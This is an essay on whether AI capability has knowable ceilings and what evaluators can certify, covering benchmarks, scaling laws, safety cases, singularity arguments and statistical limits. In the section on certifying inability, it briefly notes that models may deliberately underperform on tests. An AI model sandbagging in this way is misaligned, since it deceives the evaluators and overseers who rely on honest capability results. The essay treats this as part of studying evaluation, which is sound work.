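# Do the Capability Gains of Learned Systems Have Ceilings That Can Be Found, and What Can Be Certified Without Them?

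## What a ceiling is and why a certifier needs one

Suppose an artificial intelligence (AI) model scored 60 on a test last year and scores 75 today. The share of the possible progress it has made depends on the best score it could ever reach. If that score is 100, the model has gained 15 of the 40 points available, or 37.5%. If it is 80, the share is 75%, and if it is 76, the share is 94%. The formula is (75 − 60) ÷ (best reachable score − 60), and the best reachable score cannot be calculated from the two measured scores alone.

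A *ceiling* is the best value that a named measure can reach under stated conditions, which are the method of building the system, the resources spent on it and the task. The conditions are part of the definition because a new method or a larger budget can raise a ceiling that held under the old ones. For measures of error, where lower is better, the best reachable value is called a *floor*. These limits matter to companies deciding whether to pay for a larger training run and to governments deciding how to regulate the resulting system, but in most cases nobody knows what they are.

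Published scores do not always make clear what 100% means. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software problems, a chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, puts the best performance at about 60% in 2024 and close to 100% in 2025. The same chapter gives the best raw score in February 2026 as about 76.8%. The figure near 100% is a percentage of a human baseline, while 76.8% is the share of problems solved. The survey's summary page, Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), reports the rise to near 100% without mentioning the baseline. A human baseline is also not a ceiling, because models can exceed it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, human experts score 81.2%, and models reached 93% in 2025.

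A perfect raw score may be out of reach too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. Reviewers judged 59.4% of them, about 82 problems, so flawed that even the most capable model or person would find them extremely difficult or impossible. If all 82 are impossible, a model that has not seen the answers can score at most about 84. A rise from 60 to 75 would then be 64% of the possible progress, rather than the 37.5% it would be with a ceiling of 100.

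### Learned systems and how people score them

A learned system is software that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. When the system makes mistakes during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance.

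Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn in stages. The first and most expensive is *pretraining*, in which the model predicts the next piece of text across an enormous number of examples. The *pretraining loss*, the average error of those predictions, measures success at this stage. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the loss for that step is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, 1/8 gives 3 bits, and 1 gives 0.

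No predictor can reduce its average loss to zero on ordinary text, because text is partly unpredictable. A record of fair coin tosses is an extreme case. The best possible predictor assigns heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each, so its average loss is 1 bit per toss, however large it is and however long it trains. That bit is the *irreducible loss*, a floor on error. It is also a ceiling on performance, since no predictor can do better over the long run than a probability of 1/2 for the true outcome. On any measure, a floor on error sets a ceiling on performance, because performance rises as error falls. For example, if the answer key of an exam is wrong on 5% of the questions, a candidate who knows the whole subject will still be marked wrong on those questions and score 95%.

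However, the equivalence holds for only one measure at a time. We cannot infer from a floor on prediction error how good the model can become at chemistry, or how much its users will value it. Bengio and colleagues note that particular abilities can appear abruptly while overall performance improves smoothly. They also recall that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 although its technical gains matched expectations.

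After pretraining, developers usually apply *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever led to rewarded attempts. A computer can often check answers in mathematics and programming and give the reward automatically. It cannot check politeness, honesty or helpfulness in this way, so developers use *value learning*, which means training a system to act on what people want. Commonly, people judge samples of the model's output, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward. A ceiling here would be the closest match between the model's behaviour and people's wishes that such training can achieve.

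Researchers compare finished systems using *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark reaches *saturation* when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Some scales have no maximum, so a score on them doesn't show what fraction of the possible progress a system has made. One example is Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two models, which are then rated much like chess players. Stanford HAI lists the leader's rating in March 2026 as 1,503.

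The other main tool is the *scaling law*, a formula fitted to past results that relates performance to computing power, data or model size. A common form is L = E + A/Cᵃ, where L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, and E, A and a are fitted positive constants. As C grows, the second term shrinks and L approaches E without reaching it, so E is an estimate of the floor. Bengio and colleagues report that the regularity has held over six orders of magnitude of model size, but they call scaling laws "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees". Scaling laws may fail at scales nobody has tried.

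### Three certificates and what each requires

Certifying a system means vouching to others, such as customers or regulators who cannot repeat the tests, that it has reached a stated level or has not passed one, and stating the evidence. People ask for three kinds of certificate: that a system has improved, that it is close to as good as it can get, or that it cannot do a certain dangerous thing.

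A certifier can show that a system has improved without knowing its ceiling, but needs two results on the same measure under the same conditions, and a difference too large to put down to chance. To keep conditions equal in its raw comparison on SWE-bench Verified, Stanford HAI counted only results from one shared agent program, the software that lets a model read files and run commands, so that differences in score would reflect the models. Such a comparison can still fail if the models have seen the test problems in training. OpenAI found that this had happened, since every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem's wording, for at least some tasks. It concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful gains in real programming ability.

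To certify that a system is close to its best, a certifier needs to know something about its ceiling. Such a certificate could help a company decide whether to keep training, or a buyer decide whether to wait for the next version. An upper bound on the ceiling is enough: if the score is 75 and the ceiling is at most 80, no more than 5 points remain. A test marked out of 100 automatically gives an upper bound of 100, but this is a weak bound, since the same system could still gain up to 25 points. It also applies only to the test. A model that scores 99 out of 100 in school arithmetic can gain at most one more point on that exam, but it may still have a lot of room to improve in the rest of mathematics.

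A certificate of inability also depends on a ceiling, but here the system already exists, and the ceiling is the most that anyone could get it to do. *Elicitation* is the effort to bring out what a model can do through prompts, tools, further training or more computing time. A certifier of inability claims that the system stays below the dangerous level under every form of elicitation that users could realistically apply. A single success refutes that claim, and failed attempts support it only as far as the testers tried hard enough.

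*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sets out what this kind of argument has to establish. A red team, a group of testers who play the attacker, works out how users or the system itself could bring about an unacceptable outcome. It then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a system unable to do them could not carry out those strategies either. The developer shows that the system fails these tasks even after training aimed at them. The argument also requires that the extra training reliably brings out the system's abilities, that the system stays incapable while it learns or while people modify it in use, and that the red team is about as good as real users at finding strategies. These premises matter most because they let the developer infer what anybody could obtain from what the testers obtained. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar case, split into a series of capability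 "red lines" with evidence that the system does not cross each one, but offers it as an illustration without claiming it would be sufficient.

The premise about elicitation is hard to defend. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the evaluation group METR found that on certain tasks, changing the elicitation affected results much more than changing the model version. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that a developer's evaluation gives a lower bound on capability and never an upper one. Models that can deliberately underperform on tests make this problem worse. Benchmark averages are also the wrong statistic for this purpose. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends a few well-funded attempts in which people clear away incidental obstacles, such as website checks against bots, because the best case is what matters. Even this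 gives only a better lower bound. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that, on anything like present budgets, clean test results cannot certify the absence of harmful behaviour that is rare enough.

A certifier can still vouch for a system's inability without knowing its ceiling if the ceiling plainly lies far below the line. It takes no elaborate argument to show that a spam filter cannot design a virus. Certifying inability becomes difficult when systems come near the line. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

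### Warnings against assumed limits

A certifier who has no measured ceiling may be tempted to assume one, which the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) advises against. The Capability Caution Principle, number 19 of the 23 principles that came out of a conference on beneficial AI, advises people to "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits" on future AI capabilities because there is no consensus on them. The California Legislature's resolution *California ACR 96* (2023) restates the principle word for word.

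The principle applies only to strong assumptions made without consensus. It does not assert that capabilities are unlimited, and it leaves room for a limit that somebody has proved or measured. Conn (2017), in *How Smart Can AI Get?*, an article on the Institute's own website, interprets it more strongly, to mean that it is safer to assume no upper limits at all until there is concrete evidence. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist whom Conn interviewed, defended this with an analogy to cryptography, where designers plan for the worst case. He argued that if people prepare for a maximally capable AI and turn out to be wrong, "we will still be in great shape". Another interviewee, Dan Weld, agreed with the principle but disliked its apparent suggestion that superhuman AI was close, which he thought distracted from job losses and from terrorists misusing AI.

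Conn's version is a reasonable rule for deciding how much protection to build, because wrongly assuming a limit could get people hurt. But it can't support a certificate, because it provides no bound. The condition in the original wording still applies, since Bengio and colleagues find little agreement among experts on whether capabilities will level off, keep improving or accelerate between now and 2030.

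In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, published in March 2025, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini argues more specifically that no known law limits language models the way physical laws limit towers (Carlini, 2025). He is answering critics, who often compare the models to a tall tower that gets its builders closer to the moon but will never take them there. He says critics have instead predicted things the models would never do, and models have since done many of them. He includes a prediction of his own, having been confident around 2021 that a system trained to predict the next word could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs.

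He lists four remaining candidates for a ceiling and notes that three had already partly failed. One was that a model cannot surpass its training data, yet models trained on weak players' chess games had learned to play better than any game in that data. Another was that a model performs a fixed amount of computation per output and so cannot solve problems that need many steps. The critics were right that there is a limit, but it applies to each piece of text the model produces, not to the whole answer. A model that writes out its reasoning first can produce thousands of pieces for one answer.

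Carlini thought that the inability to generate new knowledge was perhaps the last barrier for language models he could think of, though he found the claim hard to state formally. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still listed mathematical and scientific problems requiring novel insight among the things most experts agreed AI could not do. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, produced with the company's model Claude. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, as the Hindustan Times reported in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Mathematicians are still working out whether the proof contains new concepts, but it settled a question that had been open since 1859. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility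 that this ability does not extend much beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

Each crossed line shows that the ceiling is higher than somebody thought, but no number of them can show that there is no ceiling, and Carlini does not suggest otherwise. He allows that the burden of proof may fall on whoever promises a machine better than people at everything, and he lists ways in which progress could stall, including a shortage of data, computing power or money. He advises anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to write down in advance the specific achievement that would refute it. He himself expects something to stop capabilities from growing exponentially, though he has "no earthly idea" what it will be.

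## Stating the claim: no limit, or a limit nobody knows

"AI has no limit" can mean that scores will eventually pass every level anyone could name, or that nobody has yet found the level at which they stop rising. Writing the claims with their quantifiers, the words "every" and "some", makes the difference clear.

Let m(t) be the best score on a measure up to time t, under stated conditions, and let B be a level on the same scale. The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is".

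| Claim | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Named bound | The score never passes this particular level B | for the given B, ∀t: m(t) ≤ B |
| Some bound | There is a level that the score never passes | ∃B ∀t: m(t) ≤ B |
| Unbounded | Whatever the level, the score passes it at some time | ∀B ∃t: m(t) > B |

Any measure is either bounded or unbounded, and never both. If there is no level that the score never passes, then the score passes every level at some point, which is what "unbounded" means. Naming a specific bound implies that a bound exists, but knowing that a bound exists does not tell us where it is.

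"No known limit" means that nobody has established a named bound. The score may be unbounded, or it may have an *unknown bound*, a level that it never passes but that nobody can identify. "There is no limit" and "there must be a limit somewhere" are both further claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The order of the quantifiers is also easy to get wrong. "At every moment there is a level that systems have not passed" (∀t ∃B: m(t) ≤ B) is true of any measure, bounded or not, because every score so far is a finite number. Critics can therefore always point to something that models cannot yet do, but this does not show that a limit exists. A measure can also improve forever and remain bounded. For example, scores of 90, 99, 99.9 and so on rise at every step but never pass 100.

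The claims also assume that t increases without end. If development stops one day, the record contains finitely many scores, and the largest is trivially a bound. The question is therefore what would happen if development continued under the stated conditions.

### Two sums that look alike

The harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., grows without limit even though each term is smaller than the one before. We can see why by grouping the terms. The first group, 1/3 + 1/4, is more than 1/4 + 1/4, or 1/2. The next four terms, 1/5 to 1/8, add up to more than four times 1/8, which is also 1/2, and the next eight terms add more than 1/2 as well. We can keep doubling the size of the group and adding more than 1/2 each time, so the sum eventually passes any number. It grows very slowly, taking 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 1.5 × 10⁴³ to pass 100.

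Raising each denominator to the power 1.01 changes the terms from 1/n to 1/n^1.01. Even the millionth term is only 13% smaller, but the new sum has a limit. Grouping its terms in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on shows why. The block that starts at n = 2ᵏ has 2ᵏ terms, none larger than 1/2^(1.01k), so it adds at most 1/2^(0.01k). That maximum shrinks by about 0.7% from each block to the next, and the maximums for all the blocks add up to about 145. The sum can therefore never pass 145, and a more exact calculation puts its limit near 100.6.

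| Number of terms | Sum of 1/n | Sum of 1/n^1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| 1 million | 14.4 | 13.5 |
| 1 trillion | 28.2 | 24.7 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 230.8 | 90.6 |
| Limit | none | about 100.6 |

Slowing growth does not show that there is a limit. The harmonic sum gained 7.5 from its first thousand terms and only 6.9 from the next 999,000, and many people would see a plateau in its graph. Whether there is a limit depends on how the slowing continues. Past a million terms, each doubling of the number of terms adds the same 0.69 to the harmonic sum, so it has no limit. The first such doubling adds 0.60 to the other sum, and each later one adds about 0.7% less than the one before, which is enough to give that sum a limit.

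A limit may also be too far off to matter. The sum of 1/n^1.01 has a limit of 100.6, but its first trillion terms add up to only 24.7. Somebody who can compute only a trillion terms would reach the same 24.7 if the limit were somewhere else. They would reach 28.2 with the harmonic sum, which has no limit, but their total would still be restricted by the number of terms they can compute.

### A ceiling belongs to a measure and a set of conditions

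Accuracy, the share of questions a system answers correctly, cannot pass 100%. Statisticians often prefer its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. An accuracy of 90% has log-odds of 2.2, 99% has 4.6, 99.9% has 6.9 and 99.99% has 9.2. Each tenfold cut in errors adds about 2.3. If a model's accuracy climbs through this series forever, its log-odds grow without limit while its accuracy stays below 100%, even though both measure the same answers.

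A claim that gives a specific bound keeps its meaning under this kind of rescaling. On the exam with the faulty answer key, saying that accuracy stops at 95% is equivalent to saying that log-odds stop at 2.94. The claims "some bound" and "unbounded" may not keep their meaning, since a change of scale can turn one into the other, so both need a stated scale.

Claims about ceilings also need stated conditions, and chess shows how much these matter. The ceiling of a *budget* is the best that a given program can play with, say, one second a move on one computer. The ceiling of a *method* is the best that the same program could play with any amount of time and hardware. The ceiling of the *task* is perfect play. The ceiling set by *physics* is the best play by any machine that could exist. A program that follows every possible line of play to the end of the game would play perfectly with unlimited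 time, so the ceiling of that method is the ceiling of the task. But there are far too many lines for any physical computer to follow, and on a real budget the program plays badly.

An announcement that AI has reached a limit may refer to the limit for a particular budget or the limit for a method. In the scaling law L = E + A/Cᵃ, a developer with computing power C cannot get the loss L below E + A/Cᵃ. E is the limit for the method, however large the budget. Spending more on computing power lowers the budget's limit but not the method's, while a better method may lower both.

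### General capability has no agreed scale

Chess has rules that decide who is better, but public arguments about limits are mostly about general capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that there is no good vertical axis on which to plot it. To say that progress is speeding up or hitting a wall, we need an interval scale, on which every unit stands for the same amount, as a degree Celsius does. Benchmark scores usually only rank systems. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better.

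Lewis examines measures meant to do more than this. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark equals σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates models, and σ is a standard S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. It then finds the values that best fit all the known scores. When α is 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Those sizes come from the choice of curve, and a straight line cut off at both ends fits the data about equally well.

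Lewis grants that changing the curve would leave the broad trend much the same. The bigger worry is that the index applies the same shape of curve to every benchmark, while designers build new benchmarks to separate current models. If capability were levelling off, and each new benchmark were only slightly harder than the last but separated models more sharply, the index could keep rising in a straight line and hide the ceiling.

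METR, an evaluation group, publishes another measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that a model completes in half of its attempts. By this measure progress looks exponential. Lewis gives 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6. If minutes were units of capability, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale it is about 1.3 doublings. Lewis concludes that the ECI's steady line and the time horizons' steep curve are essentially the same picture with a transformed axis.

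A time horizon of h minutes can be rescaled to h/(h + 60), which gives 0.83 for Opus 4.5 and 0.92 for Opus 4.6. The new scale ranks all models as the old one did, but no model can score above 1. If the data establish only the order of the models, we cannot use them to determine whether general capability is bounded.

The best reply is to ask narrower questions. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier post, makes much the same complaint but is less critical of measures with natural units, such as the profits an AI agent earns or how much faster people work with AI than without it. It counts time horizons among them, which Lewis would dispute. In a comment on Lewis's essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a reader pointed out that temperature was not simple to measure either. A thermometer based on the expansion of gas and one based on electrical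 conductivity agree only at the points where their makers calibrate them to agree. The reader recommended the engineers' approach of choosing an outcome that matters, choosing something measurable, and repeatedly testing whether the measurement predicts the outcome. Lewis also regards temperature as the hopeful precedent, but notes that AI has few fixed points like freezing and boiling for calibrating a scale.

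I would be wrong to call this a rescue of the general claim, because narrower questions replace it.

Whether models will ever complete a particular task that takes a skilled person a week is a question about a specific level of capability, and the answer does not depend on the scale used to measure capability. The claim that "general capability is unbounded" still has no definite meaning.

Another commenter on the essay argued that capability is bounded for any one technology. For example, a spear maker might have to choose between two sticks, two stones and two ways of binding them, where only one combination works. A maker who picks at random succeeds one time in eight, while one who knows everything always succeeds, so intelligence can improve the chance of success at most eightfold. With twenty such choices the maximum is about a millionfold, and it keeps growing with the number of choices,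 so no single bound covers all technologies.

### Three philosophical positions on open-ended improvement

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives a careful version of the argument that AI could go on improving itself. He starts from an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965, that a machine better than people at designing machines could design one better than itself, which could do the same in turn. Chalmers adds a minimum step, δ, by which each system must exceed its creator. The crucial premise is the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

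In the most extreme version, the first new generation takes two years and is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than its designers. The next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + 1/2 + ... adds up to 4, there would be infinitely many generations within four years, and intelligence would pass every finite level. Chalmers says physics would prevent this, whether through relativity, quantum mechanics or a finite supply of energy. He concludes that, unless something such as a disaster or a decision to stop intervenes, there will be systems at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He therefore rejects a specific limit, one a little above the human level, without claiming that intelligence is unbounded. A finite number of generations is enough to pass that limit. At 10% a generation, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations.

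The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of exponentially shrinking increases reaches a limit. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answered that the minimum step δ rules out such a series by definition, and that critics should attack the premise that the steps keep coming. The answer is correct, but it makes the argument depend entirely on that premise. If the gains halve each time, as in 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. If each gain is instead 10% divided by the generation number, as in 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, improvement is unbounded because the harmonic series diverges. However, doubling the starting level then takes about 620 generations, and multiplying it by 100 takes about 6 × 10¹⁹. Both cases show "diminishing returns", but McDermott's objection covers only the first, in which the gains shrink exponentially.

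Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with one example. He suggests that Alan Turing had only somewhat more design ability than an average person, but that this difference led to a computer where the average person would have produced nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single data point from the beginning of computing, while easy discoveries remained, and cannot show what happens over many generations. The example also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer. Both criticisms seem right.

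Thorstad also gives five general reasons to doubt sustained rapid growth. First, an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Second, good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s. Third, bottlenecks hold up whole processes. If engineers can speed up only nine-tenths of an algorithm's work, the algorithm can run at most ten times faster, however fast that part becomes. Fourth, physical constraints get in the way, as they have for transistors only about ten atoms wide. Fifth, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

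These are mostly reasons to expect slower growth, and Thorstad says they do not make an intelligence explosion physically impossible. Only the bottleneck and the physical constraints are actual ceilings, and the tenfold ceiling in the bottleneck example applies to one algorithm, which a better one could replace. The evidence of linear gains also depends on the scale used to measure them. Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers had already noted that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version of it, perhaps a logarithmic one. Thorstad invited opponents to supply a plausible metric that shows consistent exponential growth. METR's time horizon, published the following year, is a candidate,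 but it cannot settle the dispute if Lewis is right.

Thorstad's warning against extrapolation is better supported. In a well-known 1960 model, extrapolating the accelerating growth of the world's population gave an infinite population by 2026. The United Nations projected in 2019 that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100, and in 2024 that it would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. The speed of growth, whether rapid or slow, does not prove whether a limit exists.

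The physicist David Deutsch makes a broader claim about progress of every kind. According to Quillette's *The Unconstrained Vision of David Deutsch* (2019), he holds that any physical transformation the laws of physics allow can be achieved with the right knowledge. The Marginalian (2011), presenting his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, reports his view that progress is unbounded.

Deutsch's principle is compatible with a ceiling on any particular measure. If physics or logic caps a score, higher scores are among the things the principle counts as impossible. He claims that people will not run out of problems they can solve, which resembles the spear example, where each technology has a bound but the whole collection has none. "Given the right knowledge" is also a large condition, because a transformation may be achievable in principle even if no existing training method would ever find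 the knowledge it requires. A passage from the book, reproduced in Deutsch's *The Principle of Optimism*, describes optimism as "a way of explaining failure, not prophesying success". Taken that way, optimism is a reason to keep looking for a better method after one stops improving, but not a basis for predicting whether or when anyone will find one.

### Finite hardware runs finitely many programs

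We can prove that some bound exists for a fixed computer. A machine with N bits of memory can hold at most 2ᴺ different programs. If we test each program on the same task under the same conditions and give it a finite score, we get a finite list of scores. One score must be the highest, and no program on that machine can beat it. The proof works for any such measure and requires no theory of intelligence.

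But it does not give the value of the bound. One gigabyte of memory is 8 billion bits, and the number of programs it can hold has about 2.4 billion digits, so nobody could find the best one by trying them all. The bound also applies only to that machine. Each extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible programs, so the best score may rise without limit as computers grow, even though each computer has a ceiling.

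Some limits exist even though no general procedure can find them. Computer scientists have studied how long very simple programs can run before they stop, leaving aside those that never stop. There are finitely many programs of each size, so each size has a longest run. In the standard version of the problem, the longest run is 107 steps for programs with four internal states and 47,176,870 for programs with five. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can calculate the longest run for every size.

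The remaining question is whether the ceiling for real computers is just above present systems or far beyond them, and the only arguments about this are from plausibility. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the maximum possible intelligence. People may be the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science, but that would not be a reason to think they are the most intelligent possible. These arguments make a ceiling near the human level unlikely, but they do not give a certifier a number to use.

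## What a finite record of results can settle

A certifier who cannot calculate a ceiling still has a record of results, perhaps a few dozen scores on one benchmark. Formal learning theory, a field shared by philosophy and computer science, studies what anyone can conclude from such a record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) traces the field to work by Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold in the 1960s. In the field's basic model, an inquirer receives an endless stream of observations and may state a conjecture after each one.

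A claim is *refutable* if, whenever it is false, some finite part of the stream of results will contradict it. It is *verifiable* if, whenever it is true, some finite part will rule out every alternative. "All ravens are black" is refutable, because one white raven disproves it, but not verifiable, because the next raven could always be white. In an example from *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (Genin and Kelly, 2017), someone watching an unknown program can verify that it halts, but never that it will run forever.

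"The score never passes B" has the same form as the claim about ravens. One score above B would refute it, but twenty years without such a score would not verify it. A claim with a deadline, such as "No model will score above 90 before January 2028", can be both refuted and verified, because the answer will be known by then.

### A guess that settles without a signal

The claim "some bound exists" is harder to settle, because no finite record can even refute it. However high the recorded scores go, the bound may be higher. Gold proposed a weaker standard for such cases, *identification in the limit*, which allows the inquirer to be wrong any finite number of times but requires them to eventually reach the right answer and keep it.

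A simple method meets this standard whenever a bound exists. After each result, the guess is the smallest whole number at least as high as the best score so far. Scores of 71.5, 74.2, 74.8 and 76.8 produce the guesses 72, 75, 75 and 77. If the true ceiling is 95.5, the guess never exceeds 96, so it can rise only a finite number of times and ends at a true bound less than one point above the ceiling. If the score is unbounded, the guess never stops rising.

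The method never indicates when its guess has changed for the last time. The Stanford Encyclopedia borrows William James's phrase that "no bell tolls" when inquiry reaches the truth. We could add a rule that declares the guess final after ten years without a change, but after any such ten years, a higher score could still appear in year eleven.

No method can always settle on "bounded" when the scores have a bound and on "unbounded" when they have none. Suppose such a method existed, and let an adversary choose the scores. The adversary holds the score constant until the method answers "bounded", which it must eventually do because a score that stayed constant forever would be bounded. The adversary then raises the score by one point, holds it there until the method answers "bounded" again, and repeats this forever. The score then has no bound, but the method keeps returning to "bounded"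 and so never settles on "unbounded".

Gold used the same kind of argument to prove that no method of learning languages from examples can succeed with every language in a collection that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite language. In *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996), Kevin Kelly proves the general theorem that a method can reliably pick the correct hypothesis from a list exactly when each hypothesis amounts to a series of refutable claims joined by "or". Unlike "the score is unbounded", "some bound exists" has this form, because it means that the score never passes 1, or never passes 2, or never passes 3, and so on.

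| Claim | Can a finite record refute it? | Can a finite record verify it? | Can a method settle on it exactly when it is true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score does not pass B before a given date | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The score never passes B | Yes | No | Yes |
| Some bound exists | No | No | Yes |
| The score is unbounded | No | No | No |

The "yes" for "some bound exists" has little practical use, because the method has no deadline for settling on it. A method that guesses wildly for a century and sensibly afterwards also succeeds in the limit. Learning theorists answer this old objection by adding a second goal of changing one's mind as few times as possible. In the raven case, an inquirer who has seen only black ravens may then say that all ravens are black, or give no opinion, but may not say that a white one exists. Applied to AI, the rule would let a judge say that B will never fall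 but forbid a prediction that it will. This is poor advice for anyone choosing safeguards, because it counts all retractions equally, although wrongly promising that a dangerous level is out of reach could do far more harm than an unnecessary precaution.

The impossibility result also has a gap, because it applies only to methods that must work for every possible stream of scores. If a judge knew that progress never pauses for more than two years unless it has ended for good, then more than two years without a new record would verify that it had ended. Nobody knows anything like this about AI, but anyone who infers a ceiling from a plateau is assuming something similar and should state the assumption.

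A judge can also choose an easier task. *Language Generation in the Limit* shows that an algorithm can eventually produce new, correct sentences of an unknown language, even when it could never identify the language. Likewise, a regulator who needs to know whether a system will pass a certain level before the next review does not need to know whether the system has a ceiling.

### Why samples give lower limits on a maximum

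So far we have treated each observation as certain, but real test results vary by chance. A coin that lands heads a thousand times might still be fair. Genin and Kelly relax the standard to allow for this. They call a statistical claim verifiable if, for any chance of error we accept, there is a test that stays within that limit and, when the claim is true, becomes ever more likely to confirm it as the sample grows. By this standard, "the coin is exactly fair" is refutable but not verifiable, because a coin with a small enough bias would produce nearly the same results. "The system succeeds in fewer than 1% of its attempts" is verifiable, because enough trials will distinguish a rate of 0.9% from one of 1%.

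A finite record of results can set a lower bound on the highest result a system can produce, but not an upper bound. Suppose an AI agent runs a simulated business 1,000 times and its best profit is $80. Its maximum is then at least $80. But a second agent could behave identically except that it makes $1 million once in 100,000 runs on average. The chance that 1,000 runs of the second agent include no such success is 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%, so the two agents' records will usually be indistinguishable.

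Suppose a statistician has a formula that gives a correct upper limit 95% of the time, whatever the agent is like. For the second agent, it must give at least $1 million in 95% of cases. It must then do so almost as often for the first agent, whose records look the same. We can repeat the argument with a billion dollars, or any larger sum, and with successes as rare as we like. So no formula that always gives a finite limit can be correct 95% of the time for every agent. If the scale has a maximum, such as 100 on a test, the formula can do little more than return that maximum.

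Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved results of this kind for averages, which a rare, enormous value can also shift. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, restates their proofs and notes that they extend to the top of a distribution. Without further assumptions, nobody can guarantee a finite upper limit on the top of a distribution at any fixed confidence level, even 1%.

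Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, showed that one-sided statements remain possible for many such quantities, including the number of peaks in a distribution. A statistician can say with 95% confidence that there are at least three peaks, but cannot put a similar upper limit on the number, because there might be more peaks too small to show up in the sample. Donoho's lower limit is the smallest number of peaks in any distribution reasonably close to the data.

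Here, too, a question that no single sample can answer may be answerable in the limit. Devroye and Lugosi (2002) found that a growing sample can settle whether a distribution has a single peak, if settling it only requires a rule that eventually stops making mistakes. They contrast this with Donoho's result. As with the guessed bound, the statistician would not know when the mistakes had stopped.

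Upper limits therefore have to come from assumptions. *Optimal Confidence Bands for Shape-Restricted Curves* makes this point about estimating a curve from noisy data, where useful limits on both sides usually require an assumption such as smoothness. Different assumptions can fit the same results but give very different limits. Suppose a benchmark score goes from 60 to 70 to 75 in successive years. If we assume only that the yearly gains never grow, next year's score can be at most 80, but the score can keep rising without limit after that. If we assume that each gain is at most half the one before, which also fits the three scores, the score can never pass 80.

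### The rule of three

A certificate of inability is often based on a record with no successes. Suppose a system makes n independent attempts at a dangerous task, each with the same probability p of success. The probability that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this probability 5%, since any higher p would produce n failures in a row less than 5% of the time.

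To find it, we solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend this *rule of three* to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. They give it for n above 30 and credit it to the statistician James Hanley.

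With 300 failures and no successes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 3/300, or 1% (more precisely, 0.994%). This is a weak guarantee, because at a success rate of 1%, a user who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A certifier who wants to show that the rate is below one in a million needs about 3 million attempts without a success.

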